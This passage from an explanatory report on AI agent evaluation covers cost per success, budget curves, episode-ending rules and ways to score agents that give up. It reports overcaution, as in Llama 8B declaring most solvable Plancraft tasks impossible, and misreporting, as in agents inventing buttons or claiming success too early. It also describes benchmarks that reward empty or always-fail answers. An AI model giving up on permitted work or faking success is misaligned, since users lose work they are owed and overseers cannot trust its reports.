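| A | 40% | $0.10 | $0.25 |
| B | 80% | $0.90 | $1.13 |
| C | 55% | $0.60 | $1.09 |

A has by far the lowest cost per success, but it fails 60% of the tasks. B solves 40 more tasks per hundred for an extra $80, or $2 per extra success. If a person would charge $20 to do each task that the agent fails, B is the better choice.

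### Plotting cost against success

A plot with cost on one axis and success rate on the other shows both. An agent is on the Pareto frontier if no other agent is at least as good on both and better on one. In the example, all three agents are on the frontier because each cheaper agent is also less successful.

C is still a poor choice. Randomly sending half of the tasks to A and half to B would solve 60% at an average cost of $0.50, which beats C on both counts. Some researchers therefore draw the frontier with straight lines between agents and drop any agent that falls below a line. They also include the point where cost and success are both zero, since using no agent is an option. The steepest line from that point leads to the agent with the lowest cost per success. The slope of the next line shows the price of each further success, which is $2 here.

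*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) made an influential case for such plots. It argued that without a limit on spending, an agent can often raise its success rate by trying again. A higher score may therefore reflect only more spending. The success rate of AlphaCode, an early programming system, rose from almost 0% to over 15% with a thousand retries and to over 30% with a million.

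Kapoor and colleagues compared three elaborate agents with some very simple methods on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The elaborate agents debugged their code, reflected on errors or searched through alternatives. One of the simple methods ran GPT-4 up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time, until the code passed the example tests. It was about as accurate as the best elaborate agent. Two of the elaborate agents cost over 50% more than this method, and the third, LATS, cost over 50 times more. The comparison shows that the original papers had not established what caused their agents' gains, though harder problems may still need reflection and planning.

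Another simple method started with a cheap model and moved to more expensive ones only after a failed test. Sun and colleagues tried a similar method with current models, running each at its lowest effort and repeating failed tasks at its highest. Compared with always using the highest effort, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%. The lower cost is more informative than the higher success rate, because a second attempt can only add successes. However, four of the eight models cost more with this method. A fairer test would also give the high-effort agent a second attempt.

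The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used cost plots for 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total. The most expensive model was on the frontier in only one benchmark. On Online Mind2Web, which sets tasks on live websites, one combination of model and harness cost $171 and another cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by two percentage points.

Being on the frontier is, by itself, only weak evidence that a model is a good choice. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it in seven benchmarks, more than any other model, and cost $0.10 per million input tokens. A very cheap model can stay on the frontier with a low success rate because few rivals are as cheap. Whether it is good enough depends on how much a failure costs. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) assigns a price to each error and finds that, on hard mathematics questions, reasoning models are the better choice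 once a mistake costs more than $0.20. If waiting also costs up to $5 a minute, that threshold rises to about $10.

Sun and colleagues price waiting at $33.54 an hour, the average American wage. At that rate, waiting makes up over 80% of the total cost for GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench at every setting they compared. Starting at low effort saves 19.5% of this total but only 4.8% of the provider's bill. The estimate counts every second the model spends writing as a second of lost work. It is reasonable for someone watching the screen but much too high for someone who leaves the agent running overnight. Evaluators can avoid choosing a wage by reporting time separately, as *SWEnergy* (2025) does, alongside energy and memory use.

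More recent evaluations include cost in their design. *DeltaSelect* (2026), a method for testing changes to coding agents on a limited budget, reports the score and cost of every evaluation so that developers can adopt a change because it raises the score or because it lowers the cost. *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces USACOArena, a programming contest in which agents spend credits from a fixed pool on tokens, tests and elapsed time.

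### Success within a budget

An agent may solve most tasks cheaply and a few at great expense, which an average cost may not show. Fan and colleagues therefore plot the share of tasks an agent solves against its spending limit per task. Someone with 50 cents per task can see which agent solves the most tasks within that budget. The curves can cross, so the best agent for a small budget may not be the best for a large one.

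To turn a curve into a score, they take the area under it up to a maximum budget $B$ and divide by $B$. If $F(x)$ is the share of tasks that the agent solves for at most $x$, then

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{B}\int_0^B F(x)\,dx = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\max\!\left(0,\ 1-\frac{c_i}{B}\right)$$

where $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $c_i$ is what the agent spent on task $i$. The second form shows that this is another success-gated score. A success that uses a quarter of the budget earns 0.75, and one that uses all of it earns nothing. Unlike SPL, the score needs no reference solution.

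The table shows results for four coding agents, all using the open model Qwen3-32B, on 50 software issues. The budgets were 2 million tokens and 30 minutes of model time per issue.

| Agent | Success rate | Token-budget score | Time-budget score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 48.0% | 46.7% | 29.9% |
| AutoCodeRover | 38.0% | 37.1% | 33.1% |
| OpenHands | 34.0% | 22.7% | 30.7% |
| SWE-agent | 28.0% | 21.8% | 19.7% |

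Agentless ranks first on tokens but third on time. The small gap between Agentless and OpenHands on time means little because, with only 50 issues, each success is worth two percentage points. The drop from 48.0% to 29.9% is much clearer.

These scores depend heavily on the maximum budget. Agentless's token score is almost as high as its success rate because its successful runs used, on average, only about 54,000 of the 2 million tokens allowed. With a maximum of 200,000 tokens, its score would be about 35%, assuming none of those runs exceeded it. A very large maximum brings every agent's score close to its success rate. As with SPL, publishing the curve avoids the problem.

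Like SPL, the curve ignores the resources used by failed attempts, which cost per success includes. When SWE-agent ran on GPT-4o mini, its failed attempts used over four times as many resources as its successful ones. A curve drawn from runs with a generous limit may also misstate performance under a tighter one, because an agent that knows its budget may behave differently.

### Do dollar figures last?

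A common objection to reporting cost in dollars is that the figures quickly go out of date. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a result that costs $1 now would cost about 53 cents in three months and 8 cents in a year. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

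Epoch AI's figure describes the lowest cost of reaching a score, which usually falls because someone releases a better model. The cost of running a particular agent may not change. Astra's measured cost was still correct after Sol's release, but Astra became harder to justify for anyone who needs only that score. A cost comparison shows this, while a table of scores alone would show the two models as tied.

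Providers sometimes cut the price of an existing model. OpenAI reduced the price of o3 by 80% after its release. GTA1's use of o3 on the 39 desktop tasks costs about $306 at the reduced price, but the same tokens would have cost about $1,530 at the original price.

Model prices don't all fall together, so old results may no longer rank agents correctly by cost. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that reasoning models went from 83 times the price of other models to about half their price within two quarters, after the release of the cheap reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Cost comparisons between agents that use the same model are safer. Kapoor and colleagues expected their cost ratios on HumanEval to hold even if prices changed, because nearly all the spending went on GPT-4.

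Their answer to the objection is to publish input and output token counts alongside the cost, so that anyone can recalculate it at current prices. They also distinguish researchers, who may prefer a fixed measure for judging whether a design is better, from companies choosing an agent, which need to know what they will pay today. For those companies, the price is the right measure even though it changes.

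Token counts cannot fully replace prices, because a token from a large model costs more than one from a small model. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when results were plotted against tokens, but in only one when they were plotted against dollars. It used relatively few tokens, but each input token cost 12 times as much as one from GPT-5. The leaderboard lists its prices as of 24 September 2025, so readers can convert between tokens and dollars.

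The counts also need to separate cached input from other input. According to the *SWE-bench Verified Mini* page of Princeton's HAL leaderboard, its costs leave out savings from caching. In the earlier example, this would make a 40-step run look 13 times as expensive as a 10-step run, when with caching it is 7.5 times as expensive. Leaving out these savings therefore overstates cost most for agents that take many steps.

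Even accurate counts apply only to the conditions of the test. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of NovelQA, a benchmark in which a model reads a novel once and answers all the questions about it together. In this setup, a system that retrieves only the relevant passages costs half as much as one that reads the whole book. But real users tend to ask one question at a time, so the whole-book system would have to reread the novel each time. The retrieval system then costs less than a twentieth as much, with about the same accuracy.

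Updates to the harness can also change token use. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding harness, with the same model on the same 50 tasks. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens, with no statistically significant gain in success. A token count reported without the harness version may therefore be off by a factor of two within months, even if the model stays the same.

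Cost also varies by chance. When Bai and colleagues ran the same model on the same issue four times, on average the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. A 20% cost difference between two agents on a handful of tasks could easily come from this variation. To show that one agent is cheaper, evaluators need to repeat the runs and report the spread of costs along with the average.

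## How do the rules for ending an episode change a success rate?

Evaluators limit steps or spending to keep costs down, but a run that would have succeeded with more steps or money then counts as a failure. Changing the limit, or another rule for ending an episode, can raise or lower an agent's success rate or reverse the ranking of two agents, even though the agents themselves haven't changed.

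The rules fall into four groups:

- Some benchmarks end a successful episode automatically when the agent reaches the goal, while others wait for the agent to signal that it has finished.
- Some end the episode after a wrong action. In WebShop, for example, a purchase is final.
- Some harnesses stop a run after invalid or repeated actions, such as a reply that contains no recognisable command.
- Many evaluations limit steps, time, tokens or money. Plancraft allows 30 steps, and published runs on OSWorld's desktop tasks allowed 15, 50 or 100.

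### Stop signals and oracle success

In some early navigation research, an episode ended and counted as a success as soon as the agent came close enough to its goal. Anderson and colleagues advised against this because an agent can stumble on the goal without recognising it. They recommended giving the agent a DONE action and checking its position only when it uses that action. By default, the agent succeeds if it is then within twice its body width of the goal. An agent that never uses DONE fails, even if it passed by the goal.

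In the earlier example of a vase in one of four rooms, suppose a robot can't recognise a vase but visits the rooms one after another, and that entering the right room brings it close enough to count. If episodes end automatically, the robot succeeds every time and has an average SPL of 0.42, the same as a perfect searcher. If it has to signal that it has finished, it can only guess which room has the vase, and its success rate falls to 25%, while the perfect searcher still succeeds every time.

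Navigation researchers measure this difference with the oracle success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent was close enough to the goal at any point on its path. Let $d(s)$ be the distance from state $s$ to the goal and $\tau$ the permitted distance. The two conditions are

$$\text{success: } d(s_{\text{end}}) \le \tau \qquad\qquad \text{oracle success: } \min_t d(s_t) \le \tau$$

where $s_{\text{end}}$ is the state in which the agent used its stop signal. The oracle success rate can't be lower than the success rate, and the gap between them is the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal but didn't stop there.

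A large gap between oracle success rate and success rate shows that an agent often reaches the goal but doesn't stop there. A small gap is harder to interpret. If the robot that can't recognise vases walks through all four rooms and stops in the last, its oracle success rate is 100% and its success rate is 25%. If it stops in the first room, both rates are 25%, although it is no better at recognising vases.

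Researchers also differ on how to score an agent that runs out of steps. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, say an episode ends when the agent issues a stop command or exceeds the step limit, and succeeds if the agent's final position is close enough to the target. Read literally, this rule gives credit to a robot that is near the target when its steps run out. The same robot fails under Anderson and colleagues' rule because it never used DONE.

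A stop signal makes the most sense when the agent will have to judge whether it has finished, as when filing an expense report. ARC-AGI-3 instead ends each level automatically when the player meets the win condition. Players start without knowing the goal, so they also learn that they have found it when they move to a new level.

When an episode ends automatically on success, an agent can win by accident. *ARC-AGI-3* guards against this by testing every game with random play. In general, random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, and levels after the introductory one must go a million random steps without a win. Introductory levels can be easier. On the first level of the game ls20, random play has a 1 in 355 chance of winning, so an agent that could repeat the level freely would have an even chance of at least one win after about 246 tries. Automatic endings therefore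 work best alongside a limit on actions or a penalty for using many of them.

### Three agents under six rules

In a hypothetical task, an agent must take ten correct actions, and a mistake only wastes a step. Agent A chooses correctly 90% of the time and agent B 50% of the time. Agent C never makes a mistake but spends two steps on each action, perhaps because it checks the screen first.

If one mistake ends the episode, an agent that is right with probability $p$ completes $n$ actions with probability $p^n$. For A, that is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. If mistakes cost only a step and the limit is $M$ steps, the agent succeeds when at least $n$ of $M$ attempts would be correct:

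$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_{j=n}^{M}\binom{M}{j}\,p^{\,j}(1-p)^{M-j}$$

C always needs exactly 20 steps, so it succeeds every time under a limit of 20 or more and never under a lower one.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mistake ends the run, no step limit | 35% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Third mistake ends the run, no step limit | 89% | 2% | 100% |
| Three mistakes in a row end the run, no step limit | 99% | 26% | 100% |
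| 15 steps, free retries | 99.8% | 15% | 0% |
| 20 steps, free retries | about 100% | 59% | 100% |
| 30 steps, free retries | about 100% | 98% | 100% |

C has the highest success rate when a mistake ends the episode and the lowest when the limit is 15 steps. B goes from almost certain failure to almost certain success. With 30 steps, the three agents have nearly the same success rate.

If a run ends at the first mistake, the success rate measures how reliably the agent avoids errors, which matters to users when an error can't be undone, such as a payment to the wrong account. Under a tight step limit, it mainly measures speed, while a generous limit lets it measure whether the agent can finish at all, including by trial and error.

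A step limit can affect two agents differently even if they have the same average speed. B and C both need 20 steps on average, but B's runs vary in length, while C's always take exactly 20. With a limit of 15 steps, some of B's runs finish and none of C's do. With a limit of 20, all of C's runs finish, but many of B's are cut off.

Success rates also depend on task length. If the task needs 50 correct actions and one mistake is fatal, A's success rate falls from 35% to 0.5%. With free retries and 75 steps, which is still 1.5 steps per required action, A succeeds almost every time. Under the same rule, B's success rate drops from 15% to about 0.3%, because B rarely stays lucky for that many steps. On a benchmark that mixes short and long tasks, the success rate therefore depends on the mix as well as the rule.

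### What the model assumes

These percentages assume that a failed attempt does not change the next attempt's chance of success. Real agents often repeat a mistake, as the desktop agent did when it kept clicking in the wrong part of a browser window. Suppose instead that B has a 50% chance of knowing the right action at each point in the task, and that if it doesn't know the action, it never finds it. Retrying would not help, so B's success rate would be 0.1% under every rule in the table that allows enough steps to finish.

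An agent can also respond to its mistakes, as ALFWorld's agent did when it reworded failed commands. Extra steps may then help more than the model predicts.

A mistake may also use up more than one step. Some ARC-AGI-3 games, for example, have an undo command. If B needed a second step to undo each mistake, its success rate would fall from 15% to 2% with a 15-step limit and from 98% to 59% with a 30-step limit. A would still succeed 89% of the time within 15 steps.

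Losing a level in ARC-AGI-3 does not end the run. According to ARC Prize, the only valid command after a "game over" is a reset, which restarts the current level. The actions already taken still count. In the local version of the software, an agent that resets before making a move on a new level can restart the whole game. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) ends the evaluation when this happens and discards everything that follows, because the agent could otherwise replay levels it already understood and finish them in fewer actions.

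The model also assumes that the agent detects when it has finished. If the agent must send a stop signal and does so correctly in only 80% of the tasks it completes, each success rate in the table falls by a fifth.

### Runs that the harness cuts short

Some runs end for reasons that have little to do with the task. The basic language-model agent in ARC Prize's documentation must reply with exactly one action name. If the model adds a comment or sends an empty reply, the program raises an error and the game ends. A less strict version suggested in the documentation searches the reply for an action name and picks a random valid action if it finds none. The harness in ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* accepts free text that contains an available action name, and it retries invalid replies in its structured format.

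Under the strict version, formatting errors alone could decide the result of a long game. Human baselines for the game wa30 add up to 1,843 actions. If a model needed the same number, sent one action per reply and formatted 99.9% of its replies correctly, it would reach the end without a formatting error only about 16% of the time. With retries, the same errors would have almost no effect on its result.

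A cap on the length of each reply can have a similar effect. *Continual-ARC* (2026) includes results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 100 puzzles based on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of static grid puzzles. The model reached the cap before answering 61 of them, and a provider's error ended another 7, so it could have solved at most 32. *Continual-ARC* warns that this success rate mostly reflects how many replies the harness cut off.

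On ARC-AGI-3 games, a quarter of the model's replies reached the cap, and some took over 20 minutes. After two and a half hours, it had made 30 of the first level's 110 moves. At that pace, the level would have taken more than nine hours. The researchers reported no result, which avoids presenting slowness as an inability to play. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* instead marks the remaining tasks as incorrect when a model can't produce full outputs. This keeps the number of tasks the same for every model, but the score alone doesn't show how many tasks the model got wrong and how many it left unanswered.

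The ARC-AGI-3 contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, also limits a whole evaluation to nine hours. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), agents run on a single GPU without network access and play multiple hidden games. ARC Prize reserves 55 private games for the competition, so an agent that played all of them one after another would have an average of less than ten minutes for each.

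Contestants therefore have to decide when to stop each game. ARC Prize offers a template that runs GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, with an example limit of 50 actions per game, and calls this limit "the single best knob to tune". It also warns that a generous time limit for each game can make the results late, which fails the entire run. So a contest score depends on both how well the agent plays and how well the designer divided up the time.

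In online play, ARC Prize's scorecards, which record an agent's results, close after 15 minutes without activity, and the server then rejects further moves. A model that reasoned for 20 minutes before a move, as Qwen3.5-9B sometimes did, could therefore lose its run.

Spending limits can also end a run, if evaluators enforce them. ARC Prize's published testing policy limits each evaluation on its semi-private games to $10,000. Yet ARC Prize lists twelve results for GPT-6 Astra that cost between $17,332 and $49,791, so it evidently made exceptions. Enforcing the limit would have affected some settings more than others. In the standard harness, $10,000 would have paid for 38% of the run with maximum reasoning but only 20% of the run with no reasoning, which cost almost twice as much.

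### The same agent under different limits

An evaluator who records one set of runs with a generous limit can estimate the success rate under any smaller limit by counting only the successes that came within it. In ComponentBench, which tests agents on computer interfaces, limiting agents to the number of steps a person took would have removed 41% of Gemini 3 Flash's successes in one setup and 61% of GPT-5 mini's in another.

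The same method gives a rough idea of how much Kim and colleagues' limit of 10 iterations matters on Plancraft. Llama 70B's successful runs with thoughts and recipe lookups averaged about 10.6 steps under the original limit. If one iteration corresponds to one step, the tighter limit would have turned some of those successes into failures.

Cutting recorded runs short can't show what would happen under a longer limit, because nobody knows how a stopped run would have continued. It can also understate the success rate of an agent that would work faster if it knew about the tighter limit. Running the agent separately under each limit avoids both problems but requires more runs.

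Anderson and colleagues suggested varying how much experience an agent gets before the test. A robot would explore a building until it had travelled a set distance, and evaluators would then measure how well it navigated. Repeating this with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 metres of exploration would show how much each agent gains from knowing the building better. One agent might do best after a short exploration and another after a long one, and testing at a single distance would not show this.

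### ARC-AGI-3's limit of five times the human count

ARC Prize's own evaluations limit the agent to five times the human baseline number of actions on each level. If the median person who completed a level used 20 actions, the agent gets 100. ARC Prize sets this limit because testing a frontier model on the full set can cost tens of thousands of dollars. *ARC-AGI-3* says the limit may lower scores, but only negligibly, because the score for a level falls with the square of the number of actions.

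This is correct for a single level. An agent that exceeds the limit would have earned less than $(1/5)^2$, or 4%, of the level's credit. Even on the last level of a five-level game, which is worth a third of the total, the agent loses less than 1.4 percentage points.

The loss can be much larger if reaching the limit ends the whole game, because players have to complete each level to reach the next. The table shows an agent that matches the human baseline on four of five levels and takes six times as many actions on the other. It compares playing without a limit, moving on to the next level at the limit, and ending the game at the limit.

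| Slow level | No limit | Agent moves to next level | Game ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.5% | 93.3% | 0% |
| 2 | 87.0% | 86.7% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 80.6% | 80.0% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 74.1% | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 67.6% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Stopping early would reduce the score of an agent that struggles only on level 2 from 87% to 7%. The drop is larger in public games with more levels. In a game with nine levels, the same difficulty on level 2 would reduce the score from 95.7% to 2.2%.

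ARC Prize's documents do not make clear whether the game ends at the action limit. The paper says that "the agent is terminated after 5n actions", which suggests that it does. The scoring formula also suggests this, because it treats any $k$ completed levels as the first $k$. But the claim that the effect is negligible holds only if the agent loses nothing except credit for the slow level. The ARC Prize page on scoring, the developer documentation and the testing policy do not mention the limit.

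*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) states that ARC-AGI-3 itself has no hard limit on actions per level. This is compatible with the official paper if ARC Prize's evaluations impose the limit and the games do not. A game can also have its own limit. The documentation lists reaching a maximum number of actions as one cause of a "game over", but an agent can recover by resetting the level.

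*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* and *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* are more explicit about their stopping rule. Both end the entire playthrough if an agent uses 1,500 actions without completing a level, and the agent keeps the score it has earned.

A fixed limit of 1,500 actions can be looser or stricter than ARC Prize's limit of five times the human baseline. On a level with a baseline of 20 actions, the fixed limit allows 1,500 actions instead of 100. On level 6 of the game dc22, where the baseline is 578, it allows 1,500 instead of 2,890, which is only 2.6 times the baseline. The fixed limit is stricter when the baseline exceeds 300, and nine levels in the public games have baselines of at least 300. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* acknowledges this and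 recommends a higher limit for evaluations that aim to maximise performance.

*Continual-ARC* also sets the limit at five times the baseline, up to a maximum of 1,000 actions, and counts every reset toward it. However, it tests agents on newly generated levels and gives each level its own limit, so an agent that runs out of actions on one level may still be able to attempt the others.

The 87% example is probably uncommon. Later levels build on what players learned in earlier ones, so an agent that needed six times the human count on level 2 may not match people on level 3. The limit also prevents an agent from trying every possible move until a level happens to open. And ARC Prize found that once frontier models understand a game, they generally play within the human range, which suggests that few would finish a level at six times the baseline.

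But that last finding covers only completed levels, so it leaves out the runs that the limit stopped. Some of those agents might have worked out the rules a few actions later. Records of human players show that a game can have one difficult early step. According to ARC Prize, two of eleven players could not get past level 2 of the game cd82, but most of those who did went on to finish. In lf52, eight of the ten best attempts completed at least nine of the ten levels, and the other two completed only one. If an agent was slow to get past such a step, the limit could stop it just before the levels it would have played well.

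The agents' action limit depends on baselines set by human players, who had limited time. According to ARC Prize, these players attempted about nine games in each 90-minute session. The baseline for a late level therefore comes only from players who completed it before their session ended. If slower players would also have used more actions, the time limit lowers the baseline and tightens the agents' action limit.

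The action limit probably had little effect on the models that scored below 1% in March 2026, since they rarely completed a level. It also matters little for GPT-6 Astra in the adapted harness, which rarely needed more actions than the human baseline. The effect could be largest for models in between, such as Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2%. ARC Prize could test this by reporting how many games ended at the limit and rerunning some of them with a limit of ten times the baseline.

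## How should an agent that gives up be scored?

An agent can also end an episode by declaring the task impossible. On a benchmark where every task has a solution, this is never worthwhile, because giving up scores zero and carrying on might succeed. Success rate therefore favours agents that keep going until they reach the step limit, and these agents use up the whole budget on an impossible request.

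Even benchmarks meant to contain only solvable tasks include some impossible ones. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined failed runs on five benchmarks and attributed 4.7% of the failures to broken tasks, such as those that led to a dead search engine or a CAPTCHA (a test that keeps programs out). An agent that correctly reported the obstacle would still have scored zero.

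Persisting can also do damage. According to *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), agents with an unachievable goal sometimes invent buttons that don't exist, fill in the wrong fields or report success too early.

### Plancraft's impossible tasks

Plancraft (Dagan et al.) gives agents an optional "impossible" action that ends the episode. This action is the only way to succeed on an impossible task, such as crafting a diorite wall without any diorite, but using it on a solvable task counts as a failure.

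They measure these decisions with the F1 score. If $C$ is the number of impossible tasks on which the agent gives up, $F$ the number of false alarms (it gives up on a solvable task) and $M$ the number of missed alarms (it carries on with an impossible one), then

$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{2C + F + M}$$

Suppose 10 of 50 tasks are impossible and an agent gives up on 12 tasks, 8 of them impossible. It wrongly gives up on 4 possible tasks and fails to give up on 2 impossible ones, so its F1 score for identifying impossible tasks is 16/22, or 0.73.

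The table shows what happened when Dagan and colleagues added the action to the setup that already allowed thoughts and recipe lookups. Tokens per success is the average token use divided by the success rate.

| Model | Success rate | Tokens per run | Tokens per success | Solvable tasks given up | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.22 → 0.12 | 63.0k → 15.4k | 286k → 128k | 85% | 0.32 |
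| gpt-4o-mini | 0.23 → 0.20 | 55.4k → 32.6k | 241k → 163k | 60% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.30 → 0.20 | 72.9k → 25.5k | 243k → 128k | 68% | 0.38 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.52 → 0.48 | 43.6k → 17.5k | 84k → 36k | 51% | 0.45 |
| Llama 70B | 0.67 → 0.65 | 38.0k → 36.7k | 57k → 56k | 8% | 0.71 |

The division only makes sense if both averages cover the same tasks. Success rate covers the 97 solvable tasks, and the other averages appear to as well. Llama 70B gave up an average of 0.08 times per run. If that average covered all 117 tasks, the model would have given up nine or ten times per pass, and its F1 could not exceed about 0.66 even if it was right every time. Its reported F1 is 0.71. If the average covers only the 97 solvable tasks, the model wrongly gave up on about 8 of them, and the reported F1 implies that it correctly gave up on about 15 of the 20 impossible tasks.

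Success rate makes the new action look harmful to every model, while tokens per success makes it look like a large improvement for all but Llama 70B. Neither metric reliably shows whether the action is worthwhile. With it, Llama 8B lost 10 successes and saved 4.8 million tokens per hundred solvable tasks, or about 480,000 tokens per lost success. At an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens, each lost success saved about five cents. Anyone who values a success on these tasks at more than that would want the model to keep trying, even though the new action cut its tokens per success by more than half.

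A fixed budget could reverse that choice. With the action available, Llama 8B could make four attempts within the budget of one longer attempt. Based on its success rates on easy and medium tasks, four attempts would solve at most about a third of the tasks, compared with 22% for the single attempt. The real figure would be lower because a model tends to solve the same tasks each time.

The averages also leave out the impossible tasks, where giving up saves the rest of the run and loses nothing.

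### Giving up on tasks the agent would have failed

Llama 8B gave up on 85% of its attempts at solvable tasks, but most of these false alarms did little harm because it failed 78% of its attempts at those tasks even without the option to give up. The net loss was about one success for every eight false alarms.

Llama 70B without recipe lookup is a clearer case. It gave up on 43% of solvable attempts, yet its success rate stayed at 0.26 and its token use fell from 58.7k to 40.3k. Its F1 was only 0.45, because F1 counts each of these decisions as an error. They were errors under Plancraft's rules, which allow an agent to stop only when the task is certainly impossible. But a user would often want to know early that this agent can't do the task, even if another agent could.

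Some false alarms were plain mistakes. Llama 8B looked up the correct recipe for light gray glazed terracotta and had the ingredient in its inventory, but still declared the task impossible. Dagan and colleagues describe the models as "eager" to declare tasks impossible.

### Earning credit by always giving up

An agent that declared all 117 tasks impossible would have an F1 of 0.29, barely below Llama 8B's 0.32. The F1 of this strategy is $2u/(1+u)$, where $u$ is the share of tasks that are impossible, so it would be 0.67 if half the tasks were impossible. F1 scores are therefore not comparable between benchmarks with different shares of impossible tasks.

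The share of impossible tasks also affects whether encouraging an agent to stop looks like a good idea. *WebArena* (2023), a set of 812 tasks on realistic copies of websites, includes requests such as finding a shop's phone number when its site lists none, where the correct response is "N/A". The published percentages imply that 36 of the tasks are impossible. When the prompt told GPT-4 to stop if it believed a task was impossible, it recognised 28 of the 36 but wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. Without that instruction, it recognised only 16 but completed 101 feasible tasks instead of 67, and its overall success rate rose from 11.7% to 14.4%.

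Only 4.4% of WebArena's tasks are unachievable. If the share had been above about 12%, the same behaviour would have made the instruction look helpful. In Plancraft the share is 17%, and the option to stop does raise the overall score. If correct decisions on impossible tasks count as successes, Llama 8B succeeded on about 18% of all 117 tasks without that option and 27% with it.

Desktop benchmarks can also reward agents for giving up on every task. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave agents a FAIL action and made 30 of its 369 tasks infeasible. An agent that chose FAIL at the start of every task would score 8.1%, while the agents tested in the paper scored between 0.99% and 12.24%. This matters less for current agents, since *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports a score of 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified.

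An agent may get credit for giving up without saying so. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned empty responses on τ-bench's airline tasks. It succeeded on 38% of them, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. In some tasks, the customer asks for something the airline forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the scorer counted an empty response as a correct refusal. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that doing nothing passes only 5 of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks.

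Requiring an explicit answer closes this loophole, and the multilingual web benchmark *LoWAgent* (2026) keeps WebArena's "N/A" rule. Designers can also check a benchmark by running an agent that does nothing. In *MultiVerse* (2026), such an agent passed none of 397 tasks. If a benchmark includes impossible tasks, designers also need to test an agent that always answers "N/A", because it would satisfy the explicit rule on those tasks.

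### A test where models almost never gave up

Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*. They wrote 50 planning tasks in ordinary language, with eight solvable and two unsolvable tasks in each of five domains. They kept a formal model of each task hidden from the agents, so that a program could check every action and establish whether any plan existed. They made tasks unsolvable by changing a detail, such as removing the only truck in a city that was due a delivery, or asking for a tower in which the blocks rest on each other in a circle.

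They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each. In the offline test, a model read the description and returned either a complete plan or the word UNSOLVABLE, using one of six prompting methods. In the online test, it acted one step at a time under one of three agent designs, and an action that broke the rules ended the episode. Online agents had 40 calls for an unsolvable task. For a solvable task, they had three times as many calls as the shortest plan had steps, with a minimum of 20.

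Correctly declaring a task unsolvable earned a full point, as did a plan of the shortest possible length. A longer successful plan earned the shortest possible length divided by its own length, and everything else earned zero.

| | Offline | Online | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable tasks recognised | 22 of 240 | 10 of 120 | 32 of 360 (8.9%) |

By contrast, only one of 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks ended in a false alarm. The few correct detections also came from a narrow set of tasks. Of the 22 offline detections, 13 were on one task in which a robot's grippers could never pick anything up. No combination of model and method recognised more than 4 of the 10 unsolvable tasks.

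The online result partly reflects the rule for ending an episode. About nine in ten missed cases ended with a forbidden action, so the agent had no chance to notice the problem later. The offline test had no such interruption, but the detection rate was about the same.

Pooled over all runs, these results give an F1 of 0.16, while an agent that always gave up would get 0.33. F1 therefore ranks that agent above models that were right 32 of the 33 times they gave up. The benchmark's own score has a similar weakness. Always answering UNSOLVABLE would score 0.20, more than either of the smaller models scored with any of the three online designs.

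A simple alternative is the share of impossible tasks on which the agent gives up minus the share of solvable tasks on which it gives up. In medical statistics, this measure is called Youden's J and is used to assess diagnostic tests. It is zero for an agent that always gives up and for one that never does, whatever the mix of tasks. Llama 70B scores about 0.7 on Plancraft and Llama 8B about 0.1, while the pooled runs of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues score 0.09. The last two are almost equally poor at distinguishing impossible tasks from solvable ones, although one gives up constantly and the other hardly ever does.

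Both studies tested the same version of gpt-4o-mini. It gave up on 60% of solvable attempts in Plancraft and on at most one of 360 in the newer test. Plancraft's prompt included an example of the "impossible" action, which may have made giving up more likely, but the tasks and settings also differed. Because a model's tendency to give up can vary between tests, evaluators should publish their exact instructions about stopping.

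### Newer models and missing tools

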